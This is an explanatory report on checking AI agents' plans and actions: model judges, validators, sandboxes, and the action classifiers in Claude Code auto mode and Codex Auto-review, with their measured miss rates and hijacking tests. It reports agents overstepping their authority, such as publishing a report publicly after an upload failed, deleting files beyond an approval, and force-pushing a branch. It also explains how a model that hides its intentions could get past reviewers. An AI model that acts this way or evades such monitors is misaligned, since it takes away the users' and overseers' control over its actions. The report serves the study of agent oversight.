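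A simulator can run the plan in an imitation of the real environment, but somebody has to build the imitation and keep it accurate. In the branch example, an agent could try the deletion on a copy of the repository and find that the command would remove 14 branches from the shared server. A program would still need some rule to decide whether this is a problem.

Developers can combine several of these checks. *On the Self-Verification Limitations of Large Language Models* predicts that real applications will use many partial critics and treat their agreement as verification. Kambhampati and colleagues compare this to NASA mission planning, where each reviewer can at best certify that they have no objection from their own perspective. Such agreement is weaker than a proof because the critics will miss any fault that none of them checks for.

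### How well models judge plans

A second language model is the most flexible substitute for a human reviewer, because it can read a plan in ordinary English and needs no formal description. The main risk is that it will approve bad plans.

In their self-critique study, Valmeekam and colleagues ran the same loop on 100 Blocksworld problems with either VAL or GPT-4 checking GPT-4's plans. The loop ended with a valid plan for 88 problems with VAL and 55 with GPT-4. With a single attempt and no checker, GPT-4 solved 40. GPT-4 approved 92 of its final plans, but 38 of those were invalid.

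GPT-4 approved 38 of the 45 invalid final plans, or 84%. This probably overstates how often it would approve an invalid plan picked at random, because the loop stopped as soon as GPT-4 approved a plan. The final plans therefore included every invalid plan it had approved but few of those it had rejected. About four in ten approved plans did not work, which is the more useful figure for someone relying on the loop.

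Self-critique can make answers worse. *On the Self-Verification Limitations of Large Language Models* found that, across three reasoning and planning tasks, the self-critique loop often did worse than the model's first guess. Kambhampati and colleagues saw this in a puzzle similar to map colouring, where the model failed to recognise its own correct answers and replaced them with wrong ones.

Better instructions help a great deal, at least on formal problems. Bohnet, Kamienny and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing LLM Planning Capabilities through Intrinsic Self-Critique*, told the model to work like a validator by looking up each action's preconditions, checking them against the current state and writing out the next state. With this method and a majority vote over five critiques, Gemini 1.5 Pro's score on small Blocksworld problems rose from 49.8% to 89.3%. With feedback from a real validator,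 it reached 91.5%.

The step-by-step procedure accounted for most of the gain. On a set of somewhat larger problems, the method without voting raised the score from about 56% to nearly 80%. Asking the model only to evaluate the plan carefully, without checking each action, gave a final score of 57.5%. The model's most common error was still approving invalid plans, and it rarely rejected valid ones.

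These results overturn the early conclusion that self-critique is of little use for planning, but they come from problems where VAL could have checked the plans exactly. A plan to reorganise a company's files, for example, has no list of preconditions for the judge to look up. Bohnet and colleagues also found a smaller benefit on harder problems. In a difficult version of Logistics, self-critique raised the score from 18.9% to 32.8%, and feedback from a real validator raised it only to 38.8%.

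Evidence from less formal tasks is mixed and mostly concerns actions or finished work. *Why Do LLM-based Web Agents Fail?* (2026) compared a model judge's verdicts on web-browsing agents with the researchers' own. The judge and researchers agreed on 41 of 50 checks of whether a step had achieved its intended result, and on 43 of 50 final evaluations. This is encouraging, but the samples are small, and agreement rates don't show in how many of the disagreements the judge approved a failure.

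*OSWorld-Pro* (2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 models as judges of agents that operate a computer. Larger models generally did better, but the improvement levelled off. More reasoning effort also helped on most measures, but it generally made two of the models worse at judging whether a subgoal was feasible, because they became too optimistic. This weakness is worrying in a model used to judge plans, since its main purpose is to identify what cannot be done.

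Confident language can also mislead a judge. In *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure*, Advani (2026) examined customer-service agents that claimed to have completed a task when they had not. Five models judged the finished runs, and none scored above 0.65 on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Giving them the full task specification didn't solve the problem. The judges tended to believe agents that sounded sure of themselves, and a bad plan can be written in the same confident language.

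None of these studies measures how often a current model approves a bad plan, written in ordinary English, before an agent acts on it. A developer would need that figure before letting a model judge replace a human reviewer.

### A valid plan may not be a wanted one

All these checks assume that the goal is stated correctly. Suppose a user asks for the three blocks "in order, A to C", meaning from the bottom up. The agent reads this as top down and writes the goal as A on B and B on C. The validator then accepts the plan that puts B on C and then A on B. Its proof is correct, but the blocks end up in the reverse of the order the user wanted.

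Goals can also be incomplete. A PDDL goal lists the facts that must be true at the end and doesn't constrain anything else. If the goal of the branch clean-up is only that no old branches remain, a plan that deletes the entire repository satisfies it. Someone has to foresee this and add that the other branches must remain. People usually leave such conditions unsaid because another person would take them for granted.

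A model judge is more likely to catch this kind of mistake if it can see the user's original request. It might notice that "clean up old branches" doesn't clearly cover the shared server. But when a request has two reasonable readings, the judge has to guess between them, as the agent did, and if both are copies of the same model, they may well make the same guess.

Benchmarks largely avoid the problem because their designers fix the goal first. Miro-Lopez-Feliu and colleagues started from PDDL files, used GPT-5 to turn them into English and checked the results by hand. An agent has to turn a person's loose wording into a definite goal, with no original PDDL file to check it against. Kambhampati and colleagues have the user clarify the planning problem, with the model's help, before the loop begins.

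## Autonomous execution: checking actions and results by machine

A plan that looked sound can still go wrong when the agent carries it out, because it rests on assumptions about files, accounts and commands. *Shall We Approve?* (Wu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes a user who asks an agent to remove old build files and recompile a program. The agent proposes the usual command, `make clean && make`, but what "clean" deletes depends on a file in the project. The same plan and command delete only the build folder in one project, but delete the source code and its history in another.

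Agents also take unplanned actions when a step fails. According to Anthropic, one of its agents could not upload a report to an internal drive and tried to publish it on a public code-sharing site instead. Reviewing the original plan could not have caught this, because the agent attempted it only after the upload failed.

Agents can exceed their authority even without an attacker. *DelegationBench* (2026) cites results from AuthorizationBench, a set of 286 tasks based on 44 real cases of this behaviour. Depending on the setup, agents exceeded their authority in 10.5% to 26.6% of runs, and ordinary pressure led them to do so more often than prompt injection did.

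Developers use three kinds of check on a running agent. Isolation and narrow permissions limit what the agent can reach, which contains the damage from any failure, including hijacking. An automated check on each consequential action is meant mainly to catch overreach and mistakes about what the action will affect. A check of the finished work looks for missing pieces, broken code and changes that nobody requested.

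### Limiting what the agent can reach

Anthropic's *Beyond permission prompts* (2025) describes two limits that the operating system enforces on Claude Code's shell commands when the sandbox is on. By default, commands can change files only in the working folder and can connect only to approved internet addresses. The limits also apply to any script or program that a command starts. Anthropic considers both limits necessary because an agent with an unrestricted network connection could send private keys to an attacker, and one with unrestricted access to files could break out of the sandbox.

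Permissions can be similarly narrow. When Claude Code runs in Anthropic's cloud, the user's credentials for the code server stay outside the sandbox. A separate program holds them and checks each request, for example to ensure the agent sends changes only to the branch set up for the task. Willison (2026) quotes Anthropic's reasoning that credentials can't leak from a sandbox they never enter, whether the cause is the user, the model or an attacker. With its changes limited to one branch, the agent in the branch clean-up example should have been unable to delete the team's branches, however it interpreted the request.

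Hard limits also block legitimate work. Anthropic calls sandboxing safe but high-maintenance, because someone must configure each new capability. Users who are interrupted often tend to loosen their permissions. In June 2026, Anthropic found that 49.5% of active users of Claude Code's command-line version had written a rule that let some shell commands run without a prompt, and many of these rules allowed almost any command.

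A sandbox also can't stop the agent from deleting the wrong files inside its working folder, and many tasks require the agent to act outside that folder.

### How Claude Code's auto mode checks actions

In auto mode, a second model, the classifier, replaces the user as reviewer, but it doesn't review every action. Claude Code first applies the user's own rules, which can allow a command, block it or require a prompt. It ignores rules broad enough to let the agent run arbitrary code, because they would exempt the riskiest commands from review. File reads and most edits in the working folder then go ahead without review. Edits to protected files, including those that hold the repository's settings or Claude Code's own configuration, still need review.

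Almost everything else goes to the classifier, including most shell commands, web requests, calls to outside services and changes to files elsewhere on the machine. One exception is any command that Claude Code recognises as deleting a critical location, such as the user's home folder. According to Anthropic, the terminal version asks the user about such a command and refuses it if the user doesn't answer within two minutes.

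The classifier works in two stages. The first gives a quick yes or no and leans towards blocking. If it flags the action, the second stage reasons through the case before deciding. The version Anthropic described in March 2026 had more than twenty rules for blocking actions, covering those that destroy or leak data, weaken security, use code or services the agent has no reason to trust, or change shared systems. The classifier compares the action with these rules, then looks for exceptions, such as installing software the project already lists. Finally, it checks whether the user authorised the action, and a question like "can we fix this?" does not count as an instruction.

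The classifier reads the user's messages, the agent's tool calls and a file of project instructions. Claude Code removes the agent's explanations so that the agent can't argue the classifier into a bad decision. It also removes tool output, where an attacker's instructions would appear. In Anthropic's tests, including this material made the classifier worse at catching overreach. Removing the user's messages as well produced the fewest misses, but the classifier then blocked things that users had plainly asked for.

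If the agent tries to cancel a job that the user never named, the classifier can't determine from its restricted view whether the agent looked up the job's number or made it up.

A separate scan checks tool results for planted instructions and adds a warning before the agent reads them. The classifier also reviews any task the agent delegates to another agent. Without this review, the second agent's instructions would appear to come from the user, so everything in them would seem authorised.

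### What happens after a refusal

When the classifier blocks an action, the session continues, and the agent receives the reason and an instruction to find a safer approach without trying to get around the block. The user can approve a blocked action, but the approval must name the action and what makes it dangerous, and it normally covers only one action. Some blocks, such as those on sending private data outside, remain in place even if the user objects. To run such an action, the user has to leave auto mode or run the command themselves.

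If the classifier refuses three actions in a row, or twenty in a session, Claude Code goes back to asking the user for approval. Auto mode resumes once the user approves the action. Repeated refusals may mean that the classifier lacks information about the user's systems, or that a hijacked or overeager agent keeps trying to do something harmful.

This safeguard depends on someone being there to answer. In March 2026, Claude Code ended unattended runs that reached either limit. According to Anthropic's current documentation, if there is no way to ask, Claude Code now refuses the action and the agent keeps working. A few mistaken refusals are now less likely to stop an unattended job, but an agent that is behaving badly also gets more attempts.

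### The March 2026 evaluation

A classifier's false positives are the harmless actions it blocks, and its false negatives are the dangerous actions it lets through. Anthropic measured false positives on ordinary actions by its employees' agents, and false negatives on real cases of overreach and on synthetic data leaks.

| Test set | Error measured | First stage alone | Both stages |
|---|---|---|---|
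| 10,000 ordinary actions | Harmless actions blocked | 8.5% | 0.4% |
| 52 real cases of overreach | Dangerous actions missed | 6.6% | 17% |
| 1,000 synthetic data leaks | Dangerous actions missed | 1.8% | 5.7% |

The second stage reduced false positives from about 850 actions to 40, but it more than doubled the share of overreach that got through. Anthropic accepted this tradeoff because 850 refusals would disrupt ordinary work. However, a false positive usually just makes the agent retry once, while a single false negative can destroy data permanently.

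The 17% figure is uncertain because it rests on only 52 cases, of which the classifier missed about nine. A 95% confidence interval runs from roughly 9% to 30%. The cases also came from sessions in which an employee refused the action or someone flagged it afterwards, so they exclude any overreach that nobody noticed.

In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the classifier recognised the danger but wrongly concluded that the user had consented. One user had asked the agent to "clean up the PR" (pull request). The agent tried to force-push, which overwrites the history of a branch on the server, and the classifier treated the user's request as permission. In other cases it relied on the user's earlier approval of a similar action.

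This mistake is familiar from ordinary delegation, and other agents make it too. *A Gated Spec-Driven Workflow* (2026), an audit of work by coding agents, describes an agent that had approval to delete one batch of files and then deleted similar files in two later rounds without asking. A longer list of dangerous commands would not help with such errors, because the difficulty is in judging how much a person's words authorise. Anthropic tried to fix the problem by rewording the classifier's instructions, but every fix it found did more harm than good.

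Anthropic considers auto mode a large improvement for people who would otherwise turn off all checks, but arguably a step backwards for people who read every request carefully. The second group may be small, since auto mode caught far more dangerous commands than paid testers did in a later Anthropic study.

### Tests by other researchers

*Measuring the Permission Gate*, the first independent evaluation of auto mode, produced much worse results. It used 128 requests in which the user's aim was clear but the exact target, the extent of the effects or the level of risk was not. The agents took 253 actions that changed something, and auto mode let through 81.0% of those the user hadn't authorised, partly because 36.8% of all the actions were edits to project files, which the classifier doesn't review. Among the 160 actions it reviewed, it still missed 70.3% of the unauthorised ones and blocked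 31.9% of the acceptable ones.

These rates don't contradict Anthropic's 17%, because the requests were deliberately ambiguous, but they confirm that unclear consent is the classifier's main weakness. Anthropic has since changed the classifier's default model and added rules, so the April figures may not describe the current version.

Anthropic also commissioned two outside tests, which it reported in August 2026. Apollo Research, an AI safety company, attacked auto mode with synthetic examples and recommended improvements. After Anthropic made changes, the miss rate fell from 12% to 7% across the attacks Apollo had shared and a set it had withheld.

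Trajectory Labs made 720 attempts to hijack each of three Claude models running in auto mode, and none succeeded. This is weaker evidence for the classifier than it appears, because only 0.09% of attacks on average succeeded against the same models with no permission checks, which left almost nothing for auto mode to stop. Willison (2026) has asked for more independent confirmation of the result, and prefers to keep agents away from data and tools that could cause harm.

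Wu and colleagues tested auto mode's design with other companies' models as both the agent and the classifier. On 682 tasks in which a development request could lead to a specific harm, harm occurred in 14.8% of runs with auto mode and 19.7% of runs with no approval step. In 102 tasks where an ordinary-looking tool destroyed files, the rates were 62.7% and 71.6%. They attribute the misses to missing information, because the text of a command often doesn't reveal what the program it starts will do.

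Their alternative, Caper, runs each command before deciding whether to allow it. The command runs in a sandbox with no network access, and the system records which files the command changes and which connections it attempts. A model then checks this record against the user's request. If the model approves, the changes stand. Otherwise, the system restores the earlier state.

When Wu and colleagues put Caper in place of auto mode's classifier and kept the same models, harm fell from 14.8% to 10.0% on the first set of tasks and from 62.7% to 6.9% on the second. In their own test program, the same approving model blocked 61.8% of harmless matching tasks when it wasn't shown effects and 1.0% when it was. The team built the second set itself, and neither set included an attacker who adapted to Caper. Caper also can't reverse anything that happens outside the sandbox, so a step that must change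 a remote system still needs another check.

### How OpenAI's Codex checks actions

OpenAI's Codex can do whatever its sandbox permits without review, but must request approval for anything else. In a mode called Auto-review, a separate agent answers these requests instead of the user.

*Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) illustrates the effect with 10,000 actions inside OpenAI. The sandbox permitted 9,280 of them, and the reviewer approved 713 of the other 720. After the seven refusals, the agent found a safer alternative four times and stopped to ask the user three times.

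| | Claude Code auto mode | Codex Auto-review |
|---|---|---|
| What runs without review? | Reads, most edits in the working folder, and actions that a narrow user rule allows | Whatever the sandbox and the user's rules allow |
| What does the reviewer read? | The user's messages, tool calls and project instructions | The user's messages, the agent's visible updates, tool calls and their output |
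| When do refusals interrupt the agent? | After 3 in a row or 20 in a session, when the user takes over approval | After 3 in a row or 10 of the last 50 reviews, when the current turn ends |
| How much overreach did the maker's test miss? | 17% of 52 real cases | 9.7% of synthetic cases |

The last row doesn't show that Codex has the better reviewer, since real and synthetic cases may differ greatly in difficulty. The companies also made opposite choices about what the reviewer reads. OpenAI's *Auto-review* documentation says that the reviewer can see tool output and occasionally looks up missing information itself. This should help it identify an unfamiliar job or file, but it also exposes the reviewer to text an attacker may have written. In the Trajectory Labs test, 5.83% of attacks on Codex succeeded with Auto-review, compared with 19.03% with full access and no reviewer. OpenAI released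 a new version after the test.

Both systems make probabilistic judgements, and neither company presents its reviewer as a guarantee. Trębacz and colleagues add that Auto-review can't protect against a model that hides its intentions, because such a model might make a request that looks harmless or do damage within the sandbox. Anthropic has put most of its engineering effort into limiting what agents can reach, because any probabilistic defence will sometimes fail.

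### Checking the finished work

A finished task can be wrong in ways that no single action reveals. *Finding Side-Effect Loopholes in AppWorld and WorkArena Verifiers* (2026), an audit of programs that score agents on office and app tasks, distinguishes three kinds of error: the agent may leave out part of the request, add something nobody asked for, or correctly complete a different task. To detect all three, a checker has to compare the complete states before and after the run, including every record added, removed or changed, though it can ignore details such as timestamps. A checker that looks only for the requested change will miss additions.

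Software tests often have this limitation too. For code, a version-control system can reveal additions by listing every difference in the files it tracks. A program should produce the list, because an agent's account may be wrong. In *A Gated Spec-Driven Workflow*, the coordinating agent had to check that each task changed only its declared files, but it approved some changes to other files.

An agent may also interfere with the checks on its work in order to finish a task. Auto mode's classifier checks actions, and by default it protects the later checks on results by blocking attempts to disable automated checks on a code server, remove security tests, or merge a pull request that no person has approved.

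Many teams still have a person review the final changes. At Nuro, a self-driving vehicle company, agents work overnight in auto mode and engineers review the finished pull requests in the morning. Anthropic's *Running auto mode in production* describes one employee there who goes back to approving actions himself when the agent reviews other people's code. He checks each review before it goes out.

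Rollback, which restores an earlier state, works only if a usable copy exists and the action changed nothing outside the machine. Version control can restore work that the user saved to the project's history, but not edits made since. Claude Code therefore checks for such edits before running any command that might discard them, and passes what it finds to the classifier.

Someone also has to decide that a rollback is necessary. Wu and colleagues tested YoloFS, a system that shows the agent a summary of its file changes after each command and lets it undo them. In the 102 tasks with a destructive tool, the agent undid changes in 66 runs, and 33 of the other 36 runs ended in harm. On the broader set of 682 tasks, harm was slightly more common with YoloFS (21.2%) than with no approval step (19.7%). The difference is small enough to be chance, but the results don't show that undoing changes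 reduced harm. Some of those tasks involved leaked credentials, and a rollback can't reverse a leak.

Making a backup before a risky step is more reliable than trying to repair the damage later. In one of Wu and colleagues' examples, a user asked for a database migration, and the command for it also deleted three tables. Auto mode allowed the command, but Caper blocked it after detecting that the database had shrunk from 32 KB to 20 KB. The agent then read the migration script, copied the database and ran only the script, which left the tables intact.

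## Assisted planning: a person and an agent write the plan together

While the plan is still a draft, assisted planning lets the user supply information that only they have and automated checks can't provide, such as which branches they meant in the clean-up example.

Assisted planning is well suited to catching misread goals. The user can also add constraints that seemed too obvious to mention, or local knowledge, such as that a colleague on leave will need an untouched branch next month. But experiments have found that people can also change parts of the plan that were already right, or accept a draft because it looks plausible. There is less experimental evidence of the benefits, partly because several experiments used tasks in which the participants knew nothing that the model didn't.

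### How a person can shape a plan

The least a user can contribute to the plan is an answer to a question. Before drafting, the agent might ask whether the user means local or remote branches. Answering takes little effort, and the question directs the user to the exact point in doubt, but the agent has to notice that the request has two readings. An agent that is confident in the wrong reading won't ask, though a written draft can still expose the mistake if it is specific enough and the user finds the relevant step.

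*Cocoa* (Feng, Pu and colleagues, 2024) criticises designs in which the agent decides what to ask the user and when, because a user who spots a problem the agent hasn't asked about has to interrupt, and so must watch constantly for mistakes. The experiments described below mostly tested editing, so they don't show how much clarifying questions raise an agent's success rate or how many questions users will tolerate.

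Editing lets the user change the plan without waiting for the agent to ask a question. In the branch example, the user could reword the deletion step, add a step that lists the branches first, or remove a step that touches the server. *How to Steer Your Multi-Agent System* (He, Kim and colleagues, 2026) names Cocoa and Magentic-UI (Mozannar, Bansal and colleagues, 2025) as designs that let people add, edit and remove plan steps directly.

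The user can also take over a step. For example, someone who knows which colleagues still use old branches could ask them personally and leave the deletion to the agent. Finally, the user can revise the plan during execution, once the first results show what the draft got wrong.

### Cocoa: a plan inside a working document

Cocoa combines most of these options in a document editor for scientific researchers. Feng, Pu and colleagues chose this setting after a preliminary study with nine PhD students, whose project documents already held to-do lists, research questions, progress updates and meeting notes. One student worried about having to give a chatbot a lot of background, then realised that much of it might already be in the document.

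When a researcher calls on the agent, it writes a proposed plan into the document as a list of steps. The researcher can edit the steps, add new ones and assign each to themselves or to the agent. The steps then run like cells in a computational notebook, where data scientists run code one piece at a time and inspect each result before moving on. The researcher can correct a step's output, run the step again or change the rest of the plan.

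In one example, the plan is to summarise methods for collecting human feedback. The researcher adds relevant papers that the agent's search missed, and after three completed steps the agent asks for guidance on the fourth.

Feng, Pu and colleagues doubt that larger models alone will remove the need for this kind of help. Experts rarely write down the judgement they use in research, so training data contain little of it. There is also often no single correct procedure to check a plan against.

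In a lab study with 16 researchers, Cocoa gave participants more control over the agent than a strong chat interface did, and was no harder to use. Participants often moved back and forth between planning and execution. Seven other researchers used Cocoa in their own work for a week and valued being able to divide the steps explicitly between themselves and the agent. These findings do not show whether more control leads to better plans.

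### Mode, scope and level

He, Kim and colleagues studied that question with plans for multi-agent systems, in which a central planner divides a task among specialised agents. Each plan is a graph whose nodes are subtasks and whose arrows show which subtasks need the results of earlier ones. The researchers describe every change to a plan by its mode, scope and level.

| Axis | Options | Example from the branch clean-up |
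|---|---|---|
| Mode | Structural: the user edits the plan directly. Semantic: the user describes a change and the model makes it. | Remove the step that touches the server, or write "leave the shared server alone" |
| Scope | Global: the change can affect the whole plan. Targeted: it affects only a selected part. | Have the model redraft everything, or only the deletion step |
| Level | Low: add, edit or delete one item. High: merge, split or replan several. | Reword one step, or split "delete old branches" into "list them" and "delete them" |

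Written feedback about the whole of a plan P produces a new plan

P′ = planner(P, Δ),

where Δ is the feedback. If the user selects only a part S, the model rewrites that part and the software joins it to the rest:

P′ = planner(S, Δ) ⊕ (P \ S).

The join, ⊕, works only if the new part still has the inputs and outputs that the rest of the plan requires. For a structural edit, the software applies the user's change exactly, without using a model.

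The team built a prototype called AMBIPOM that offers all these options and compared it with a simpler version limited to global feedback and low-level edits. Thirteen people from an industry research lab used each version to repair plans for four questions, such as the average number of chapters in the Harry Potter books. They reached a correct answer on 71% of the tasks with the simpler version and 64% with the full one. The gap is four answers out of 52, which is too small to show that the extra tools did harm, but there is no sign that they helped.

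The extra tools did make structural editing feel easier. Participants rated its mental effort at 3.9 out of 7 with AMBIPOM and 4.4 with the simpler version. Their favourite tools for reshaping a plan were automatic merging and splitting, in which the user selects the steps and the model rewrites them.

Participants chose between tools by weighing effort against the risk of breaking the plan. Manual edits took a lot of work but were predictable. One participant compared global feedback to "rolling a dice" and avoided it, fearing that the model would ruin parts of the plan that already worked.

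A separate benchmark suggests that this fear was exaggerated. He, Kim and colleagues took 200 correct plans, broke them in known ways to create 1,150 test cases, and gave a model written instructions for each repair. With global feedback, the model left at least 97% of the other steps unchanged on average for every type of repair. Targeted feedback left them all unchanged but often produced a worse plan. The team ran the repaired plans for the maths problems, and 84% gave the right answer after global feedback, compared with about 55% after targeted feedback. For repairs that added a missing step, the figures were 86% and 13%.

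Targeted feedback did worse because a change in one place often requires matching changes elsewhere. Showing the model the full plan while it rewrote the selected part raised the overall score for targeted feedback to about 66%. The comparison isn't entirely even, since the global instructions identified steps by number and the targeted ones only referred to the selection. But global feedback also did better on 51 faulty plans that GPT-3.5 Turbo had produced by itself, with another model simulating the user. It repaired about 62% of the maths plans in that set, while targeted feedback repaired none.

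### The Plan-Then-Execute experiment

The largest of these experiments, the Plan-Then-Execute study by He and colleagues, recruited 248 participants online. Each worked through the six tasks in a simulation with an agent based on GPT-3.5-turbo. The study assigned participants to four groups of 60 to 64, which could step in during planning only, execution only, both or neither.

People involved in planning could add, delete, edit or split steps. Those involved in execution saw each action before it ran and could accept it, send feedback or specify a different action by hand. Nobody could change the plan once execution began.

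The researchers chose three tasks for which the model had written a flawed plan and three for which its plan was correct. They rated every final plan from 1 to 5, where 5 meant the plan covered all the requirements and included every necessary detail. The table shows the average ratings and how often each group ended with a correct result. The table gives both averages where the two groups that could edit plans had different ones.

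| Task | Plan rating, unedited | Plan rating, people could edit | Correct: no involvement | Correct: execution only | Correct: planning only | Correct: both |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two currency exchanges (flawed plan) | 2.0 | 2.3, 2.4 | 0% | 0% | 10% | 13% |
| Credit card payment (flawed plan) | 3.0 | 2.9 | 78% | 72% | 66% | 75% |
| TV repair booking (flawed plan) | 3.0 | 2.7, 2.9 | 44% | 42% | 36% | 52% |
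| Alarm setting (correct plan) | 5.0 | 4.3, 4.8 | 95% | 89% | 75% | 82% |
| Flight booking (correct plan) | 5.0 | 4.6, 4.8 | 98% | 91% | 92% | 90% |
| Trip to Japan (correct plan) | 5.0 | 4.7, 4.6 | 6% | 23% | 3% | 22% |
| Average | 3.8 | 3.6, 3.7 | 54% | 53% | 47% | 56% |

Editing clearly helped on one task, the currency exchanges. The model had put two transactions into one step, but the agent could take only one action per step, so it always missed one of them. People could fix this by splitting the step, and the tutorial had explained the one-action rule. Even so, only about one person in every eight to ten finished with a correct result.

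On all three tasks with a correct plan, editing lowered the average rating. On the alarm task, involvement in planning also made the result significantly less accurate. Deletions may partly explain this. Participants deleted steps 394 times, compared with 183 additions and 126 splits, and some complained that the plans were too detailed. In this system, sub-steps held details such as dates and account numbers, and deleting a step also deleted its sub-steps, so someone who was only tidying the plan could easily have removed information the agent needed.

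Involving people in execution helped most on the trip to Japan. The plan was correct, but the agent tended to choose an itinerary that didn't match the request. A person who saw the choice could reject it. Success rose, but only from about 5% to about 22%.

The currency task shows a drawback of separating planning from execution. People involved only in execution could see that a transaction was missing but could not add a step, and none succeeded. One participant said they would rather plan, test, observe and then return to the plan. Cocoa allows this, and He and colleagues recommend letting people correct the plan and its execution together.

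People involved in planning reported more mental demand, time pressure and frustration than those who weren't, and they were less confident in the plan. Average accuracy didn't differ significantly between the groups. The money and bookings in the tasks weren't real, and participants could earn a bonus of only £0.05 for each good plan or correct result, so they had less reason to be careful than someone paying their own credit card bill.

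### Accepting a plausible draft

He and colleagues expected that editing a plan would make people better at judging whether to trust it. They asked participants whether they trusted the plan to produce a correct outcome, and counted an answer as calibrated if the person trusted a plan rated 5 or distrusted one rated lower. About half the answers were calibrated, and the share was almost the same in all four groups.

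The currency plan is the clearest evidence of misplaced trust. Between 80% and 89% of the people who couldn't edit it said they trusted it, although it never produced a correct result for them. The credit card plan is weaker evidence. Trusting it counted as an error because it was rated only 3, but the agent completed that task correctly 78% of the time without help, so people who trusted the plan were usually right about the outcome they had been asked about.

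A plausible draft may also influence someone who is writing their own plan. Valmeekam and colleagues tested this in the human-in-the-loop part of their first Blocksworld study. Of the 23 people who planned without help, 17 (74%) produced a valid plan, compared with 18 of the 22 (82%) who first saw a plan by Instruct-GPT3. The researchers call this gain modest, and it amounts to fewer than two people in a group of this size. They report statistical tests only for time and mental workload, and neither differed significantly. For accuracy, Fisher's exact test on the published counts gives a p-value of about 0.7, so a gap this large would often arise by chance.

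The team repeated the experiment with GPT-4's plans and larger groups, with 49 people working without suggestions and 48 with them. This time they tested the difference in accuracy with an independent-samples t-test, and it was not significant (t = −1.21, p = 0.22). Time and workload didn't differ significantly either. Three of the 48 judged an incorrect suggestion to be correct, and two of those three submitted it as their own plan.

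These studies had little chance of showing a large benefit, because most people can solve a small Blocksworld problem without help and these models usually could not. It is mildly reassuring that so few people in the second study adopted a bad plan, but they could check each move against four simple rules. A plan to book a repair or reorganise some files is harder to check, and in He and colleagues' study most people trusted the flawed plans.

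Careful checking is also hard to sustain. In the AMBIPOM study, where sessions lasted 70 to 171 minutes, participants inspected intermediate results carefully at first but later accepted outputs that merely looked plausible. They were experienced users who had said at the start that they usually verified language model output.

### Which findings depend on a weak model

Newer planners make far fewer mistakes than the model He and colleagues used, which was already old when their study appeared in 2025. In a test by He, Kim and colleagues, three models each wrote plans for the same 200 questions. GPT-3.5 Turbo produced 51 faulty plans and another 16 that the software couldn't read. GPT-4o-mini produced 28 faulty plans and GPT-5-mini produced 5.

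The number of errors affects whether editing is worthwhile. Let q be the share of drafts that are faulty, r the rise in the success rate when people edit a faulty draft, and d the fall when they edit a good one. The overall change in the success rate is then

q·r − (1 − q)·d.

In the groups involved only in planning, editing raised success on the currency task by 10 percentage points and lowered it on the flight task by 6. If editing repairs 10% of faulty drafts (r = 0.10) and damages 6% of good ones (d = 0.06), it improves the average only when more than 37% of drafts are faulty. GPT-3.5 Turbo was close to that level, with 34% of its plans faulty or unreadable. For GPT-5-mini the share was 2.5%, so repairing every faulty plan would raise success by at most 2.5 percentage points, while damage to good plans would lower it by nearly 6.

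This is only a rough illustration, because r and d each come from a single task. A stronger model would probably also reduce d, since it could work out a detail that the user had deleted. The failures during execution depend even more on the model. Even with a perfect plan, GPT-3.5-turbo failed a third of the time, almost always because it got an action's details wrong or produced no valid action. The average accuracy of about 50% is therefore weak evidence about current agents.

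The findings about people may carry over better to stronger models. These models also write plausible plans, and if fewer of the plans are wrong, users have even less reason to read each one closely. An unnecessary edit can damage a good plan, whichever model wrote it.

Assisted planning is mainly meant to help when the user knows something the agent doesn't, a problem that a better model doesn't solve. The Blocksworld and Plan-Then-Execute studies could hardly measure this benefit. Both gave the person and the model the same complete description of someone else's task, so participants could correct the model's reasoning but had nothing to add about the goal. Real requests often leave out information, which was a common cause of the failed customer-service runs that Barke and colleagues examined. When missing information makes a draft faulty, r should be much higher than 0.10, because the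 user may need only a sentence to correct it. Cocoa's week-long trial came closer to these conditions because the researchers who took part worked on their own projects.

It therefore makes sense to have the user check the goal, the constraints and any facts the agent has assumed, and to have software check the plan's internal consistency. When He, Kim and colleagues inspected the faulty plans in their comparison, most of the errors were broken links between steps or mismatched inputs and outputs, and the overall logic was usually sound. A person can easily miss such errors in a long plan, but a simple program can detect them. The researchers recommend automatic warnings for unconnected steps and mismatched inputs, along with a preview of each edit's effects before the user applies it.

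## Supervised planning: approving the whole plan before it runs

Approving a plan takes less effort than writing one with the agent, but a single decision before execution has to cover everything the agent does afterwards. Approval works only if the agent waits for it and then roughly follows the plan. Software can stop an agent from starting early, but keeping it to the plan is harder.

### From exploration to approval

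Claude Code and CoCo Desktop follow the same basic sequence in their plan modes:

1. The agent explores. It can read files and look things up, but it may not change the project.
2. The agent writes a plan and shows it to the user.
3. The user accepts the plan, rejects it or returns it with comments.
4. If the user accepts, the software lifts the restrictions and the agent starts work.

Exploration lets the agent replace guesses with facts before anyone reviews the plan. In Snowflake's CoCo Desktop, the agent can search the code, list files, query a database without changing it and ask the user questions, but it can't install packages, build the program or commit changes. Its plans typically have three to eight steps. The agent can also suggest planning first, for example when a request is ambiguous or affects many files, and the user can decline.

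When auto mode is available in Claude Code, its classifier normally decides which commands the agent may run while planning. Otherwise, the user must approve any command outside a fixed read-only list. The classifier allows more useful exploration, but it can wrongly approve a command that changes something.

When the plan is ready, the user can approve it and continue in auto mode, approve it and review each edit, or keep planning and tell the agent what to change. By approving the plan, the user also chooses how closely to supervise the work. If the user started the session with bypassPermissions enabled, one of the options approves the plan and also turns off further prompts for the session, which someone concentrating on the plan could easily overlook.

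Users also have to opt in to plan approval. Claude Code sessions usually start in auto mode, so anyone who wants to see a plan first must switch to plan mode or make it the default.

### Software restrictions and written instructions

A software restriction blocks a forbidden action whatever the model writes. An instruction is only part of the text the model reads, so the model might not follow it.

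Claude Code's plan mode normally blocks edits until the user approves a plan. In sessions where bypassPermissions mode is available, however, the block isn't enforced. The agent is still instructed to plan without editing, but if it tries to edit a file, the edit goes through without a prompt. In August 2026, Anthropic reported that 25% of interactive sessions started in bypassPermissions mode, which means that switching to plan mode in those sessions would not block edits.

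In auto mode, a classifier can enforce restrictions that the user states in the conversation. If the user writes "wait until I review before deploying", the classifier should block deployments until the user lifts the restriction, even if the agent concludes that the review has happened. But Claude Code doesn't store the restriction as a rule. The classifier finds it by reading the conversation at each check, so the restriction may be lost if Claude Code removes the message that states it when shortening a long conversation. To guarantee that an action is blocked, Anthropic recommends a deny rule, which applies in every mode.

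### The Replit incident

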